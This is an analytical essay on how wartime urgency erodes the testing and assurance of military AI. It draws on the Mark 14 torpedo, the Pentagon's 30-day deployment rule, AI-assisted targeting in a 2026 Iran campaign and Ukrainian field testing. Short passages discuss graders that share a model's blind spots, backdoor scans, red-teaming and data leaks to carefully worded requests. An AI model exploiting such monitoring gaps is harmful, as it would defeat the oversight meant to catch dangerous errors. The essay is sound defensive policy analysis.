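Here p is the chance that the test finds a fault, H is the harm the fault would cause, c is the harm from each day of delay, and d is the number of days.

Commanders may not count all of the harm, H. If the victims would mostly be bus passengers in another sector, or if the fault would appear only a year later, a commander might count a tenth of it. The expected benefit of testing then looks like half a life, and even the half-day test seems too slow. A law or a distant waiver authority can correct this by taking the decision away from the commander, but it can also force the troops to wait for a ten-day test that causes more deaths than it prevents.

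### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a barely tested submarine torpedo, the Mark 14. It was meant to pass under a ship and explode when a sensor detected the hull's magnetism, with a contact exploder as a backup. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Bureau of Ordnance began production after two live shots, one of which failed. One failure in two shots is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

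*Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. Crews used exercise torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a pass beneath the ship as a success. Money was the main reason for avoiding live tests. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to the Naval Submarine League, and few officers would risk destroying one.

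The Mark 14 torpedo had three main faults, and each hid the next. It ran about ten feet too deep. When crews corrected for that, the magnetic exploder often went off too early. When they switched it off, torpedoes struck ships squarely and failed to explode, because the impact bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism. That mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3, which nearly doubled the forces on it.

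The depth fault went unnoticed because the recorder that checked the torpedo's depth had the same error as the gear that controlled it. Both measured water pressure at points where the flow past the hull lowered it, so both gave readings that were too shallow. Checking the recorder in still water didn't reveal the error, which appeared only at speed. An AI grader that shares training data with the model it grades could miss the model's errors in the same way.

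The bureau was slow to believe its users. In October 1941 its torpedo station at Newport found signs of a four-foot depth error but did not tell the submarine commands. In January 1942, after many complaints, the bureau sent experts to Pearl Harbor, and they blamed poor maintenance and timid captains. That June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired into fishing nets off Western Australia and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. By then submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. The bureau disputed his method and conceded only in August, after the head of the Navy intervened. A year later, Lockwood's crews fired three torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff. One did not explode, and after a diver recovered it, engineers found the bent pins. The Navy needed 21 months of war to fix all three faults.

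Historians still disagree about who was to blame. The Naval Submarine League credits the bureau with responding promptly to the last fault, and *A New Perspective*, in The Submarine Review, argues that new information calls for substantially rewriting the usual story. The German navy had almost the same set of faults, so the problem was not unique to the American bureau.

No law required the net and cliff tests. Lockwood ran them because they were quick and cheap, he had the authority to order them, and his crews badly wanted the answer after watching torpedoes fail. The crews would have had no such reason to look for a fault that appeared only when the enemy chose to trigger it.

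The case also shows that a rule users think is dangerous can lead them to falsify records. The Navy refused captains' requests to switch off the magnetic exploder. Some captains switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired extra torpedoes. A ministry that punishes operators for bypassing a faulty AI safeguard should expect false logs too.

### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

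The Pentagon adopted a wartime approach to AI seven weeks before the Iran war began. Its strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing, certification and permission to operate software among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

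The strategy also changes managers' incentives. Officials will track how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how much it helps the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission benefit. None of these figures measures a hidden safety property. A manager who spends a month on red-teaming will look slower than one who does not, which is the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the board to shorten the time for testing and authorisation, and foresees tension with suppliers' usual safety guardrails.

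A statute gives more protection than a policy because the board cannot waive it. But it does not guarantee the staff to do the work, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed. A new government can drop its predecessor's policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum, replaced a Biden-era one and discarded its layers of pre-deployment review. NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which sets out the senior review of autonomous weapons.

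### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Commanders used the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, rank targets and match them with weapons. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Central Command counted 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. This is consistent with the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

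*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also cites a claim that Maven has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. This presumably refers to targets the system can process, since it is far above any reported rate of strikes. Small error rates matter even at the lower rate, because a system that made one serious mistake in 1,000 targets would make about 13 in 13,000.

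It is unclear how much language models contributed. In *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, Terrill (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a court statement that xAI's Grok helped forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. Stanley did not explain how operators used it. He was supporting the dismissal of a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. He also argued that the Pentagon would be less able to keep pace with adversaries if xAI could not keep upgrading the model.

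On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports Central Command's preliminary findings that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. If they are right, testing the model alone would not have prevented the strike. Software that flags any target whose record nobody has recently checked might have helped. This check would add seconds to each decision, not counting any human review, so a requirement for it has a good chance of lasting through a war.

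### Whether testing has kept pace

Kane and Chaudhry agree with the Pentagon that many of its old barriers should have been removed long ago. But they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. When it opened its classified networks to more AI suppliers in May, it did not add test facilities, staff or lawyers to match. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it.

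The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This is weak evidence about testing in particular, but it suggests that waiving rules is not enough to speed up the projects.

The Pentagon bases its case on what AI does in combat. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools sift data in seconds, letting leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. In Seck (2026), *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley says necessity spurred the Air Force's special operations command to apply available machine-learning tools in combat. If he is right that an AI tool saved a lot of aircraft, some of them, and perhaps their crews, would have been lost had it arrived a month later.

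That is a good argument for quickly fielding a tool that troops lack altogether, but the 30-day rule mostly concerns replacing one model with a newer one. Units can keep using the old model while testers examine the new one, so during the delay they go without only the new model's advantage over the old. In the formula above, c is therefore often much smaller than the total benefit of military AI.

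Kane and Chaudhry reply that hasty testing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. The Iran campaign offers little support for this so far, since operators apparently did not wait for better evidence before using Maven more. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that Stanley described troops' appetite for it as "insatiable".

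The torpedo crews lost trust only after failures they could see. Hidden faults leave trust intact, which may be worse. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Assurance may therefore help less by speeding a system's first adoption than by preventing a collapse in its use after a scandal. Officers can also use it to learn when to trust a model less. Either benefit easily justifies testing an urgently needed tool for a day or two, but not for three months.

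### A monthly test by hand and by machine

Suppose a ministry wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its planning model makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 trials. This takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and the supplier delivers a new version every month. A person needs ten minutes to run and judge a trial, while software needs ten seconds. In the automated test, people still check 150 of the results by hand. (All the times are invented.)

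| | By hand | Automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per version | None | 8.3 hours |
| Staff time per version | 499 hours | 25 hours |
| Duration with three testers | 21 working days | One night and one working day |
| Staff time for 12 versions | 5,990 hours | 300 hours |

Three people testing by hand would need all of the Pentagon's 30 days to test one version, and would finish just as the next arrived. A commander would be tempted to waive that test every month. If the test were automated, waiving it would save less than two days.

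The gap widens with more suppliers. If eight suppliers each delivered a new version every month, manual testing would take about 27 full-time staff, while automated testing would take one or two. If the test software cost $300,000 to build and staff time cost $100 an hour, the ministry would recover its money on the seventh version of a single model.

The hand-checked sample guards against the problem seen with the Mark 14, where an instrument repeated the error it should have detected. The sample should include some planted failures, because a grader that passed everything would look accurate on a model that seldom fails. The ministry also has to keep writing new questions. The table doesn't include the time this takes, but the ministry can do it before a version arrives, so it need not delay deployment.

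### Ukraine's approvals and field feedback

Ukraine has shortened its drone approval process since 2022 to field drones faster while under direct attack, but it has not abolished approval. The defence ministry must still approve a drone and give it a supply code before the state buys it centrally. Much of the remaining testing takes place at the front. Brave1, a government programme that began in April 2023, connects developers with military units, and since 2025 foreign companies have also been able to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try.

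Field feedback works fairly well for AI-guided drones. In a common design, the operator selects a target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. Pilots soon notice if the software loses its target, and many can talk to the developer directly. The drones are also cheap enough to lose. The pilots who wait for an improvement also benefit from it, so nobody has to order them to report faults.

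Reports from the front are much less reliable for measuring how often a system fails. Suppose units launch 1,000 guided drones and get usable video from 600, of which 420 show a hit. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if every drone without video missed, to 82 per cent, if they all hit. Counting only the drones with video gives 70 per cent. Ukraine also gives units points for confirmed strikes, which they can spend on more drones. This sensibly directs equipment to effective units, but it gives them more reason to upload a hit than a miss.

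American forces also brought developers closer to users during the Iran war. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) describes how technologists working beside staff at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps. Staff can tell a developer the same day that a cargo plan is wrong, but they are less likely to notice that the app would leak the plan in response to a carefully worded request. Field feedback can replace some tests of visible properties and of common failures in new conditions, but it is a poor substitute for red-teaming or a search for backdoors.

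### GAO's advice on faster testing

In December 2025, GAO recommended changes that would make testing faster without doing less of it. Drawing on the practice of leading companies, it advised the Pentagon to:

- involve testers when a programme first plans how to buy a system
- test in repeated short cycles instead of mainly at the end
- use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a physical system
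- collect users' opinions throughout.

Much of the delay that GAO found arose outside the tests themselves. In some cases, Air Force testers waited an extra year while officials negotiated with a contractor for its data and models. Air Force officials also said that programmes had traditionally received findings only after the final report was signed, so developers lost time they could have spent on repairs. Involving testers early could fix the first problem by getting data rights into the contract, and a shared log of faults could fix the second.

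The Army's test command told GAO that its digital ranges can run far more trials than a physical range and can simulate weather that is absent on the day of a test. Testers could fly the drone model through snow thousands of times in simulation, then make a few real flights to check the simulator. Without the real flights, they could repeat Newport's mistake of trusting an instrument they had never compared with an independent measure.

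GAO also doubts that testing is to blame for late weapons. Tests often show that a programme's plans were too optimistic from the start. Navy testers said that many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems, which leaves less time to fix what the tests find. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The Army is trying something similar with software security. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that a project launched in October speeds up accreditation, the approval that suppliers' software needs before the Army can use it. Frontier AI models will soon run some of the security tests. If the models find most of what a human tester would, the Army can keep the check and will have much less reason to waive it.

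### What would last, shrink or disappear

The table applies the five factors to American practice. Its predictions are inferences from the cases above, since no country has yet fought a long war with a full set of AI assurance requirements in place.

| Requirement | Legal force | Time per version | Probable fate in wartime | Can testers make it up later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests in changed conditions | Policy | One or two days | Lasts | Yes |
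| Backdoor scan of a small vision model | Policy at most | Hours | Lasts if automated | Yes |
| Evidence due under a signed contract | Contract | Little | Lasts | No, if nobody kept the records |
| Operational tests of major weapons | Statute | Months | Shrinks to the legal minimum | Partly, with combat data |
| Expert red-teaming | Policy | Weeks | Shrinks to a few days | Yes, on a saved copy |
| Assurance case | Policy at most | Weeks to months | Shrinks to a page or two | Mostly |
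| Independent review | Partly statute | Weeks to months | Shrinks | Partly |
| Interpretability audit of a language model | Policy at most | Weeks | Waived | Only with the weights |

Automated tests and scans would last because the board would gain so little by waiving them. Evidence requirements in existing contracts would also last, because the supplier has already promised the evidence and included it in the price, and soldiers don't have to wait while it delivers a training log. New contracts are more vulnerable, since an official who has to sign one within a week may leave out the evidence requirements.

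Operational testing of major weapons has the best legal protection. The law requires the Pentagon's test office to approve the test plans and initial testing to be complete before full production. But under pressure, the office could approve plans with fewer trials and easier conditions. Independent review would also shrink, with reviewers reading summaries instead of raw data.

A shorter red-team exercise could still be useful if it replayed known attacks automatically and gave experts three days to attack whatever had changed. The assurance case could shrink to a signed statement of the approved use, the conditions tested, the known doubts and an expiry date. Cutting most of the argument would make mistakes harder to find, but the official who signed it would still have to acknowledge the doubts.

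Almost nothing protects interpretability audits of language models from being dropped in wartime. They take weeks of scarce experts' time, no statute requires them, and officers would not notice any immediate benefit. A ministry that values these audits should do them in peacetime, on the models it is most likely to use in a war.

Ministries should also write a shorter wartime version of every requirement before a war starts. Otherwise a hurried official will cut whatever takes longest, which may be the most important part. In the 1930s, for example, the US Navy could have fired a few torpedoes into nets as a middle option between an expensive test programme and almost no realistic tests.

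### Making up waived work

Officials who waive a test often promise to do it later. This is sometimes realistic for software, because testers can attack a saved copy of the model while officers use the original. If they find a fault, the ministry can restrict or replace the model within days. But evidence that nobody recorded at the time may be impossible to recover. A supplier cannot reconstruct a training log that it never kept, and a crashed drone may leave no record of what its sensors detected.

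Clearing a backlog of audits can also become pointless. Suppose an audit takes one team two months and a new version arrives every month. After a year, the team has audited six versions and postponed six, most of which are no longer in service. The team should abandon the old versions and audit the current one, but its audits will never cover the newest model unless the ministry slows its updates or hires a second team. This is another reason to keep an audited version as a fallback.

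A waiver should therefore impose a temporary limit on how people use the system. Once the Navy knew that square hits made the Mark 14 torpedo's exploder fail, submarine crews aimed for angled hits until engineers had a repair, and fewer torpedoes failed. If the ministry waives the planning model's red-team exercise, it could keep intercepted email and informants' files away from the model until testers have run the exercise. The waiver should expire on a fixed date, so that the test becomes mandatory again even if an overworked official does nothing.
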